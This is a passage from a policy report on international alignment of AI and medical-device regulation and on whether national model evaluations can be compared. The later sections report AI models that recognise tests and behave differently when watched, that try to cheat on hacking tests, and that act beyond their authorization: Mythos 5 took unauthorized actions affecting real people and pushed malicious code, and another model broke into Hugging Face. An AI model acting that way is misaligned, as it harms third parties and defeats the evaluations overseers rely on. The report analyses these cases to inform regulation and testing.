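The FDA adopted the ISO 13485 standard but doesn't accept an ordinary ISO 13485 certificate in place of its own inspection, because it had no part in supervising whoever issued the certificate. A report from the single audit program can replace a routine inspection, because the FDA helps choose and monitor the auditors.

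### Cheaper audits and safer devices

The evidence on cost is favorable but limited. In a 2024 survey that Ishibashi presents, 85 percent of responding organizations in Japan said the program had reduced their site audits, and 67.5 percent reported a cost benefit. Ishibashi gives no sample size, and the percentages could come from as few as 40 respondents.

There is no comparable evidence on safety. Lewandowski-Walker, an FDA official at the same workshop, explained that audit reports can lead the agency to call a meeting with a company or inspect it, but did not say how often this had happened. This gap matters because participating companies supplied 37 percent of the device shipments that the FDA recorded entering the United States in 2025, and 59 percent of those in the highest risk class.

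The best argument that the program improves safety is that its auditors visit factories the FDA seldom reaches. In 2025, 65 percent of the program's audits took place outside the United States, compared with 21 percent of the FDA's own inspections. More frequent audits can also make up for less thorough ones. Suppose an FDA inspector has an 80 percent chance of finding a particular fault and comes every five years, while a private auditor has a 50 percent chance and comes every year. If the fault appears just after a visit, the inspector will take a little over six years on average to find it, and the auditor will take two.

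That calculation assumes that an auditor who misses the fault one year has an independent chance of finding it the next. PIP's auditors missed the same fraud for years because they kept checking the same documents. Relying on one audit also removes the chance that another country's inspector will notice what the first auditor missed. When the FDA receives a whistleblower's complaint about a participating company, it can ask the auditing organization to follow up, so an auditor may have to look for its own mistake.

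Regulators could test the program without waiting for patients to be harmed. They could choose a few hundred audited factories at random, inspect them a few weeks after the audit without first reading the auditor's report, and compare the faults they found with those the auditor found. The results would also show which of the 15 auditing organizations miss the most faults.

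## What alignment has done to AI laws so far

Medical device regulators have worked together for more than thirty years, but most AI laws are less than two years old, so nobody can yet count the accidents these laws have prevented. However, several of the laws changed while governments were trying to align their rules, and comparing the texts before and after shows which requirements became stricter.

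It is harder to find out why AI laws changed than to see that they did. Lawmakers respond to lobbying, accidents and worries about their own industry as well as to other jurisdictions' rules, and they may describe a change as simplification or consistency whatever the reason for it. A change is good evidence about alignment only if the new text moved closer to another jurisdiction's rule and lawmakers wanted the two to match.

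### Europe's missing standards

Like EU toy law, the AI Act of 2024 sets general requirements for high-risk AI and leaves European standards bodies to work out how a company can show it meets them. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, decides who gets credit or grades exams. They must have, for instance, an "appropriate level of accuracy". The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and expected them by April 2025, but the standards bodies were still working on them in 2026.

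In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried to certify a high-risk system without complete official standards. The system changes the plot of an interactive film according to the emotions it detects in viewers' faces. They assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organization, covering only two of the catalogue's six subjects, reliability and fairness. At first they could not tell whether the system worked equally well for people of different ages and races, because the test data did not include this information. With better data and a new model, it met the criteria for both subjects. Running tests also exposed problems that a review of the paperwork alone could have missed. The exercise improved the system but could not prove that it was legal, because the official standards were incomplete.

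In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, six days before most of them were due to apply. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is usually called the digital omnibus. According to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, the rules for stand-alone systems such as hiring software will start on 2 December 2027, 16 months late, and those for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys or medical devices will start on 2 August 2028, a year late.

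The delay will permanently exempt some systems. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling that version for years without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Under the original timetable, the same software would have had to comply from its first day on sale. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The 2024 law already contained that date, although Cooley lists it as new.

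### Why Europe postponed the rules

The EU's official reason for postponing the rules was that companies could not be sure how to meet requirements whose details were unfinished. The Commission's November 2025 proposal closely matched this reason. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules for stand-alone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar guidance were ready, and in December 2027 at the latest.

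Parliament wanted fixed dates instead, to give companies certainty, and adopted its position by 569 votes to 45 (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The final law set the deadlines at the latest dates in the proposal. Even if the standards are ready in early 2027, companies will have until December to comply.

Lawmakers were also thinking about foreign competition. The European Commission presented the proposal as part of a program to make the EU more competitive and reduce regulatory burdens. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause, citing competitiveness. The American government had also criticized European technology rules for much of that year.

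Both explanations seem partly right. The omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, and developers can meet them by following the code of practice, which was ready. If lawmakers had mainly wanted to please Washington or European model developers, those duties would have been an obvious target. But missing standards don't explain why the omnibus also relaxed the duty to train staff in using AI. Companies previously had to "ensure" a level of competence, and now the Commission and member states "support and facilitate" it.

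Europe postponed its high-risk rules partly because its own method of harmonization depends on committees that work slowly. It had postponed cybersecurity rules for radio equipment for the same reason, and medical device rules for lack of assessors. Compatibility with other countries' laws is not among the main official reasons for the delay, and Europe did not move the high-risk rules toward an American or Asian text.

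### What else the omnibus changed

Alignment within the EU reduced the AI Act's scope. Makers of machines that contain AI complained that they would have to satisfy both the act and the EU's machinery law. Most of the act's high-risk requirements will therefore no longer apply to machinery directly, and the Commission must instead write health and safety requirements for AI into the machinery rules. Whether a factory robot will face stricter or laxer rules depends on what the Commission writes.

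Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for other products. The Commission can limit the act's application in a sector whose own law already contains equivalent AI requirements. As with equivalence between countries, the result depends on how closely the Commission thinks the requirements must match. The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts unless its failure would endanger people.

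The omnibus made some parts of the EU's law stricter. The clearest example is a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators if users can easily make such pictures and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. The Commission had not proposed the ban. Lawmakers added it because of an outcry in early 2026, not because of another country's law. xAI's chatbot Grok had undressed real women in photographs at users' request.

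The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, gained sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except in fields such as policing and banking. It will receive reports of serious incidents with these systems and can inspect companies. Lawmakers also rejected two relaxations the Commission had proposed, so companies that decide their own system isn't high-risk must still enter it in a public database, and companies may use sensitive personal data to correct bias only where strictly necessary.

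### The European code and California's law

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, and California adopted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) two months later. Both require developers of the most capable models to write and follow a framework for managing severe risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

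The two texts are alike mainly because both draw on the safety frameworks that companies had already promised at Seoul, and neither copied the other. This table compares SB 53 with the code's safety chapter and the parts of the AI Act that back it up.

| | European code and AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations with over $500 million in annual revenue |
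| Risks | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and others that the developer identifies | Listed causes of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Before release | Detailed report to the AI Office | Public report with summaries of risk assessments |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used outsiders |
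| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Power to stop a model | The AI Office can restrict or recall it | None |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Europe's rules are stricter on most of the points compared, but California's SB 53 makes more information public. It requires the framework itself to be public, apart from redactions, while signatories of the European code send their full documents to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers.

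Both laws let developers decide much of what they will do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be as it applies the law. The code is more precise. For example, it asks developers to define levels of risk in terms of measurable capabilities and to say in advance which levels they consider acceptable. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped this before the final vote. They were not copying Europe, since Europe kept outside evaluation.

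One clause in SB 53 handles equivalence more carefully than the trade agreements discussed earlier do. California may let developers report incidents under a federal rule instead of its own, but only if the federal rule is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. The federal rule could therefore be slightly weaker than California's, but not much weaker.

### Whether developers follow the stricter rule everywhere

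A Brussels effect from the European code is most plausible for testing, because developers usually sell the same underlying model in Europe and the United States. If outside evaluators find a dangerous capability while testing the model for the European market, and the developer removes it, Americans benefit too.

Reports are much easier to separate by jurisdiction. A developer can notify the EU's AI Office of an incident without notifying anyone in Texas, and can send the office a detailed report that no American official sees. Anthropic, for example, published a compliance framework for California in December 2025 and kept its company-wide safety policy separate. Outsiders cannot compare the tests companies run for Europe with those they run elsewhere, because the European reports are mostly confidential.

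Not every developer accepted the code, even in Europe. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to obey the act, but a company that doesn't sign can argue for a less demanding way to comply.

Companies can also respond to a strict rule by keeping products out of the market. Fritz and Giardini, who track digital regulation for a Swiss research group, point to Meta delaying AI tools in the EU, Apple holding back AI features there, and OpenAI leaving China. They argue that such gaps in availability will grow if rules keep diverging. But Apple blamed competition law, and none of these cases involved a requirement to test a model for severe risks. Developers have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025 and under SB 53 since January 2026, and they still sell their models in the EU and California.

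### How New York rewrote its law

New York's RAISE Act is the best evidence on what alignment does to an AI law, because legislators passed one version in June 2025 and then rewrote it to resemble California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original that December on the condition that they amend it, and said the amended law would build on California's to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

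| | Version of June 2025 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of dangerous models | Illegal if it creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban |
| Size of harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50, or $1 billion |
| Loss of control | Certain failures are reportable incidents | Also a risk that developers must assess |
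| Published document | Safety protocol | Framework on California's model, with a report for each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security officials | Also a new office in the financial regulator, which can write rules |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeated violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
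| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The greatest loss is the ban, the only provision in either state's law that could have stopped a release. New York has not replaced it. A court could have interpreted "unreasonable risk", even if, as defenders of the change could fairly argue, the phrase is as vague in a statute as it is in the Hiroshima code. Even the possibility of a lawsuit might have made a developer hesitate.

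The fines fell by 90 percent. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the original fine for a first violation could have reached $10 million, or 2 percent of revenue, and the new one is $1 million, or 0.2 percent. For a company with $50 billion, the new fine is 0.002 percent, less than fifteen minutes of revenue. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent for a company that large. The European limit for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

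The effect on scope is mixed. The new law covers smaller catastrophes and treats loss of control as a separate risk. But it exempts developers with little revenue, even if they spend heavily on training, so a new laboratory with rich investors could build a very capable model while exempt.

New York's law is still stricter than California's in some ways. Its deadline for most incident reports is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, its fine for repeated violations is three times as high, and its new office can make the requirements more precise without another vote. A company that operates in both states will probably use the shorter deadline for both, since it has little reason to withhold from California an incident it has already reported to New York.

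It is unclear how much of this came from a wish for consistency. Technology companies had lobbied against the original bill. According to press reports at the time, Hochul first proposed text very close to California's, and legislators then negotiated some of their stricter terms back in. President Trump had also signed an order against state AI laws about a week before Hochul signed the bill.

Companies that disliked New York's bill may have wanted a smaller fine regardless of alignment, but alignment made one easier to get. Once California had a milder law, they could ask for consistency, which sounds more reasonable than asking for weaker rules. Without that law, they would have had to defend each change on its merits.

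### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could align state laws by pre-emption, which means overriding them with a federal law. The effect on safety depends on what the federal law requires. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without replacing those laws with federal safety requirements. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. *Global Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Coringrato, 2025) attributes the removal to opposition from both parties.

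Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn to get it into the annual defense bill, but failed. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but the threat of a lawsuit can make a state more cautious.

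Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that by September 2026 Congress was still at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal AI legislation. The main state laws on frontier AI have so far survived. Several may have become milder than they would otherwise have been, but New York is the only state where the before and after are easy to compare. The pressure has also made state laws more alike. Ziosi reports that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. States with nearly identical laws are harder to accuse of creating a confusing patchwork.

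### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord on frontier AI. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody announced a penalty for breaking it.

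The accord contained no dates, but in early December the administration's AI task force agreed on some with the six companies. By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee.

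These dates make it possible to check whether a company has kept its word, which was hard with many earlier pledges. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 30 December, before an auditor has examined anything. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so the auditor may check a developer only against a target that the developer chose. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, as European device makers do, and no government has accredited anyone for the job.

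The accord includes outside audits of developers' safety work, which legislators in both California and New York gave up on requiring. If the auditors are competent and independent, a voluntary promise will have achieved more on this point than either law. The promise could also become enforceable, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a company writes the audits into its framework, California can fine it for skipping them.

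The accord followed a series of incidents more than any effort to match other countries' rules. Duball connects it to a flood of AI security incidents, the best known of which was an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first action in October also followed an incident, in which an Anthropic model being tested submitted visa applications. The task force told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

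A few months earlier, the government's main step had been a voluntary 30-day review before release, mostly for models with strong hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the review did not let officials approve or block a launch. American policy has therefore become somewhat more demanding within a year, though almost entirely through promises.

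The accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Whether this would raise requirements depends on what happens to state laws. A federal law that added audits to what California and New York already require would be stricter than anything in the country today. If the same law overrode state laws, Americans would gain audits but could lose fines, public frameworks, incident-reporting deadlines and whistleblower protections.

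### Britain's case against acting alone

Britain has no law that requires developers to test frontier models. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that Britain should not pass one alone, because it risked regulating and then finding that it had "lost access to the frontier models". He added that having rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) explains that his argument is based on most frontier development taking place in the United States and China.

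Reynolds is right that Britain has less leverage than the EU. A developer that faced an expensive British test could delay its release there and lose only a modest share of its sales. British hospitals and companies would then have to wait for tools that their foreign competitors already used. But there is little evidence that developers would leave. They have stayed in the EU and California, which both have binding rules.

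A smaller market has also won changes from a developer before. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks, then restored it after adding privacy notices and an age check. But those changes cost little, and Italy was enforcing a law that it shared with the rest of the EU. Developers would be least likely to boycott Britain over a requirement that added little to what they already do to comply with EU law. The risk of a boycott is therefore a reason to copy an existing rule rather than have no rule.

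Officials' more specific worry, according to a report in *The Guardian* that Constantin cites, is that a new regulator might lead American companies to stop letting the AI Security Institute test their models before release. The companies allow this testing voluntarily, so a hostile developer could refuse it and still sell its models in Britain. That makes the risk real, but it also shows how much the present arrangement depends on the companies' goodwill.

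The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had reached the opposite conclusion in November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in British law that include no legal powers to examine models or stop dangerous systems, no independent verification of safety claims and no incident reporting. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne is right in principle about products on sale, but Parliament would find it much harder to regulate training and internal use in California.

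Britain had no requirements of this kind, so it has not lowered any, but waiting for other countries has kept it from adding any. If every middle-sized country reasoned like Reynolds, they would all be waiting for one another.

### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, borrows much of its structure and scope from European law. It places extra duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring, much like the EU's high-risk category. Its threshold for the most capable models is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the number California uses. But the Act leaves out most of the EU's enforcement. The largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Coringrato noticed that some other countries have also adopted the language of risk without the means to enforce it.

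Japan chose not to follow Europe because its government wanted the country to be an attractive place to develop AI. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and use, asks companies to cooperate with the government, and contains no fines. Officials can investigate serious cases and give guidance.

China's rules have developed largely separately and are in some ways the most exact. In a 2024 technical document, its cybersecurity standards committee tells providers of public chatbots to sample at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer. Neither the EU nor California sets a pass mark like that. But many of the questions concern political content, so a high score mostly shows that the chatbot is unlikely to embarrass the government. The exact pass marks are little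 evidence of how China handles other kinds of risk.

Fritz and Giardini compared 11 national AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph. All of them put the OECD's AI principles into practice, but agreement on principles had not made their requirements similar, let alone equally strict. The rulebooks emphasized different principles, with China devoting over 30 percent of its requirements to fairness and the EU 15 percent. Both banned discrimination, but China barred recommendation services from unfairly charging customers different prices, while the EU required developers of high-risk systems to check their training data for bias.

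### Which parts went up and which went down

The table compares each case with what came before it. It compares the omnibus with the AI Act of 2024, and the European code and SB 53 with the companies' voluntary promises at Seoul. It compares RAISE with its June 2025 version, and the accord with the absence of any federal requirement to have controls or audits.

| | Scope | Level | Precision | Checking | Enforcement | Main causes |
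|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital omnibus | Down, except for the new bans | Down until 2027–28, then mostly unchanged | Up, if the standards arrive | Up for systems under the AI Office | Stronger powers, but later for high-risk AI | Missing standards, competitiveness, an incident |
| European code | Up | Up | Up | Up | Up | EU legislation building on companies' promises |
| SB 53 | Up | About the same | Slightly up | Slightly up | Up | State legislation building on the same promises |
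| RAISE | Fewer companies, more risks | Down | Up | Mixed | Lower fines, new office | Alignment with California, lobbying, federal pressure |
| White House accord | Up for six companies | Slightly up | Slightly up | Up, if the audits are serious | None | Incidents |

RAISE is the only case in which lawmakers clearly changed a rule to match another jurisdiction's, and the change made its requirements lower but more precise. People who think the ban on unreasonable risk was unenforceable will consider the loss modest, while those who think a government must be able to stop a dangerous release will think the law lost its main purpose. The original version never took effect, so there are no court decisions or canceled releases to show which view is right.

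The causes of the European delay are also disputed. Businesses say nobody could have complied without standards, while critics see the delay as a concession to industry, and the omnibus contains some evidence for each view. If the standards are ready in 2027 and the EU postpones the rules again, missing standards will no longer be a convincing explanation.

Like the environmental studies, these comparisons cover texts, not behavior. The enforcement entries are especially uncertain because the AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. Small fines that a regulator imposes regularly may affect behavior more than a large fine it rarely uses.

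## Whether model evaluations from different countries can be compared

Several of these laws and promises depend on outside evaluators, so governments will be tempted to accept one another's results instead of repeating the tests. Accepting foreign results works for radios because two competent laboratories that test the same device get nearly the same measurements. It is much less certain to work for model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work.

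In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test built from unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test. Neither figure is wrong, but a law that applied to models scoring above 80 percent would cover Astra only in countries that used the adapted setup.

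### The choices behind a score

AI evaluators mostly decide for themselves which version of a model to test, which tasks to use, how to elicit its capabilities, how many attempts to allow, how to score the results and at what threshold a score matters. For a radio test, published standards settle most of the equivalent choices, down to the distance between the antenna and the instrument.

A model's name doesn't fully identify the version. A company that hosts a model may compress it to save money, or may limit how much text it can read at once. Public testing bodies from nine countries and the EU write in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) that different hosts may offer the same model with "materially different capabilities".

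Elicitation means the prompts, tools and computing effort that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a hacking task when it can only write text may succeed when it can run a program, read the error message and try again.

The number of attempts can matter just as much. Suppose a test has 100 hacking tasks. The model always solves 20 of them, never solves another 40, and has a 10 percent chance on each attempt at the remaining 40. With one attempt per task, it will solve about 24. With ten attempts, if one success is enough, its chance on each uncertain task rises to 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65 percent, and it will solve about 46. If two countries both set the danger threshold at 40 tasks, the one that allows a single attempt would clear the model and the one that allows ten would not. The higher figure is more relevant to misuse because an attacker can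 usually try more than once, but a company that wants a reliable tool needs the lower one.

A program can check a math answer against a key, but deciding whether an AI assistant's email revealed too much takes judgment, which evaluators increasingly leave to another AI model. Identical scores can also lead to different decisions if the thresholds differ, and under the Seoul commitments and the European code, developers largely set their own thresholds.

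### Three institutes test one model

The network behind the guidance began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has published three joint exercises, designed more to improve testing methods than to judge particular models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of each member's role in these exercises, found none after July 2025.

| | November 2024 pilot | February 2025, languages | July 2025, agents |
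|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models for leaks and fraud, two for hacking |
| Tasks | Math, reading, knowledge in 14 languages | About 700 prompts on crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks, in ten languages | 156 tasks per language on leaks and fraud, 119 hacking challenges |
| Participants | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, UK | The same nine |
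| Who ran the main tests | All three, except the language test (US only) | Singapore, with reruns by Japan and Australia | Singapore for leaks and fraud; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

The pilot is the best test of whether competent evaluators agree, because three institutes put the same public questions to a model that anyone could download. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples, but their scores differed by more than five percentage points (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The American institute measured 96.4 percent and the British institute 94.8. Singapore's institute first measured 89.9 percent, then 96.2 after the teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. The institutes' programs had extracted answers from the model's text in different ways and cut off its reasoning at different lengths.

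Singapore's institute at first counted almost three times as many errors as the American one, and most of them came from the test setup. If the institutes had published separately, a reader might have concluded that they had tested different versions of the model.

Debugging could not remove the disagreement on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The American institute recorded a score of 82.7 percent, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The Americans had spent extra time on the prompt, given detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. The other two gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples. All three scores were valid, but the institutes had given the model different amounts of help.

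The American and British scores differed by 9.4 points, with margins of error of 0.3 and 0.4 points. Laboratories often judge a disagreement by dividing it by the combined uncertainty, which here is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 points. The gap is almost 19 times that. The margins evidently did not include the effect of the evaluator's choices, so a foreign regulator who relied on them would have been far too confident in either score.

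This was also an easy case, because the questions had known answers, none concerned a severe risk, and experts from the three institutes met every week.

### Languages and AI judges

In the second exercise, Singapore ran nearly all the tests while other members translated prompts and reviewed answers. For most languages, the exercise therefore compared translations and reviewers rather than laboratories. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Protection against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards, was the weakest of the categories they tested.

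Some answers were hard to score. In Malay and Kiswahili, models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. In Japanese and French, they tended to avoid direct refusals, which would have sounded impolite. A scorer who looked only for an explicit "no" could misread both kinds of answer. Human reviewers occasionally changed their own verdict when they saw the same prompt again.

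The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. The tools in this exercise were simulated. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that one model passed 33 to 57 percent of the leak and fraud tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14 to 35 percent. An agent also failed some tasks if it could not use the tools, so a failure did not always mean harm.

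Two other AI models judged the same transcripts and disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41 percent of the tasks, again depending on the language. The judges were usually more lenient than people. In one task, for example, they classified a request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. If a judge disagreed on 30 percent of tasks and always erred toward leniency, a model that people passed 46 percent of the time would score 76 percent. The actual difference would be smaller because disagreements partly cancel out. But the same correction could not be applied to every language, because in Mandarin both judges were stricter than people.

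Human reviewers also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Countries with different privacy laws could reasonably give different answers, and more careful testing would not resolve the difference.

The hacking results were more encouraging. Britain, the EU and Australia started from a shared setup and changed one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the agent's instructions had no significant effect. More randomness in the output lowered one model's performance but not the other's. The choice of task set mattered most. Evaluators who share their code and starting point may therefore not need to match every other setting.

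Evaluations still need to use the same number of attempts. On one set of 79 tasks, one model solved 39 tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 45. Both models gained little from budgets above one million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), but stronger models may be able to use larger budgets productively. The network's later guidance cites British research in which larger budgets did raise success rates on hacking tasks.

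Two members, the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) and its South Korean counterpart, have continued on a smaller scale. After agreeing on the main features of the agent, they tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee.

### What the institutes agree on

In February 2026 the network listed eight points of consensus in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by its coordinator, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Members agreed that evaluators should define their purpose before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check for errors, state the uncertainty and consider different languages. They had not settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how harm would occur, what to prioritize on a small budget, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should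 be, or how to test a whole AI system and not just its model.

Under the more specific July guidance, evaluators should always score outputs in the same way, but they may adapt prompts to each model to measure its best performance. By this reasoning, Astra's adapted run is a fair measure of what the model can do, and the standard run is better for comparing it with other models. Evaluators should also record the model's host, its reasoning effort, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. They should refine their prompts on one part of the test and report results from another, so that the prompts are not tuned to the questions used for the reported results.

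The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out tests of agents, deliberate attempts to break safeguards, studies of whether AI helps people do harm, tests of how a model tends to behave, and how to interpret the results. Governments would need these to make decisions about weapons, hacking or loss of control. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

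So far the institutes have agreed mainly on what evaluators should record, not on what score is acceptable. Full records are still useful because they at least let a regulator tell when two scores are not comparable. But the records may be incomplete for the most dangerous capabilities. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but it would withhold sensitive details of weapons and hacking tests, and another laboratory would need those details to repeat the tests.

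### A model that changes after the test

An AI model that runs on its developer's computers may no longer exist in the version that an evaluator tested, so a regulator may not be able to retest it years later, as it could a physical product such as a doorbell. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that companies often build products on another company's model, which can change without their control or knowledge. These companies therefore cannot freeze the product after certification, as an aircraft maker could.

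A result can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Unlike a radio's power, a model's capabilities can increase after the test if someone finds a better way to prompt it or gives it better tools.

Radio laboratories normally test a product as the company will sell it, whereas AI evaluators may switch a model's safeguards off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes testing models for misuse with some safety filters disabled. Such tests show what someone could do with the model after stealing it or getting past the filters, while tests with the filters on show what ordinary users can do. Suppose a model completes 60 percent of hacking tasks without its filters and 2 percent with them. A regulator who mistook the first result for the second might block a product that is hard to misuse, and the opposite mistake could leave a dangerous model badly guarded.

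Test conditions can change even within one institute. UK AISI normally allowed internet access in its hacking tests until an incident in July 2026, but it no longer does, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An agent with internet access may be able to look up a solution, and UK AISI found in one analysis of hacking tests that every model sometimes tried to cheat. Scores from before and after the change may therefore measure somewhat different things.

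### When a model recognizes the test

Engineers programmed some Volkswagen diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and emit less during them. A language model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The first pattern appeared in *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI-controlled robots, where the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, compared with 39 percent of the others. This does not prove that the suspicion made it safer, since the most obvious hazards may also have looked most like tests. In another episode, a model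 suspected a test and considered refusing, but carried out the hazardous task anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior.

The British incident shows how hard such behavior is to interpret. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but in 9 of 43 runs it took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models showed similar problems, though less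 prominently.

An evaluator therefore cannot dismiss bad behavior just because the transcript contains the word "simulation". Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence. Their recommendation does not help evaluators interpret good behavior, which may also depend on the model's belief that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagreed on whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. Both organizations know these models as well as anyone, so a foreign regulator with only their reports would probably be unable to settle the question.

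Sometimes an evaluator cannot honestly give a result. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test. Other countries would need to hear about such refusals, as Europe's notified bodies now do for medical devices.

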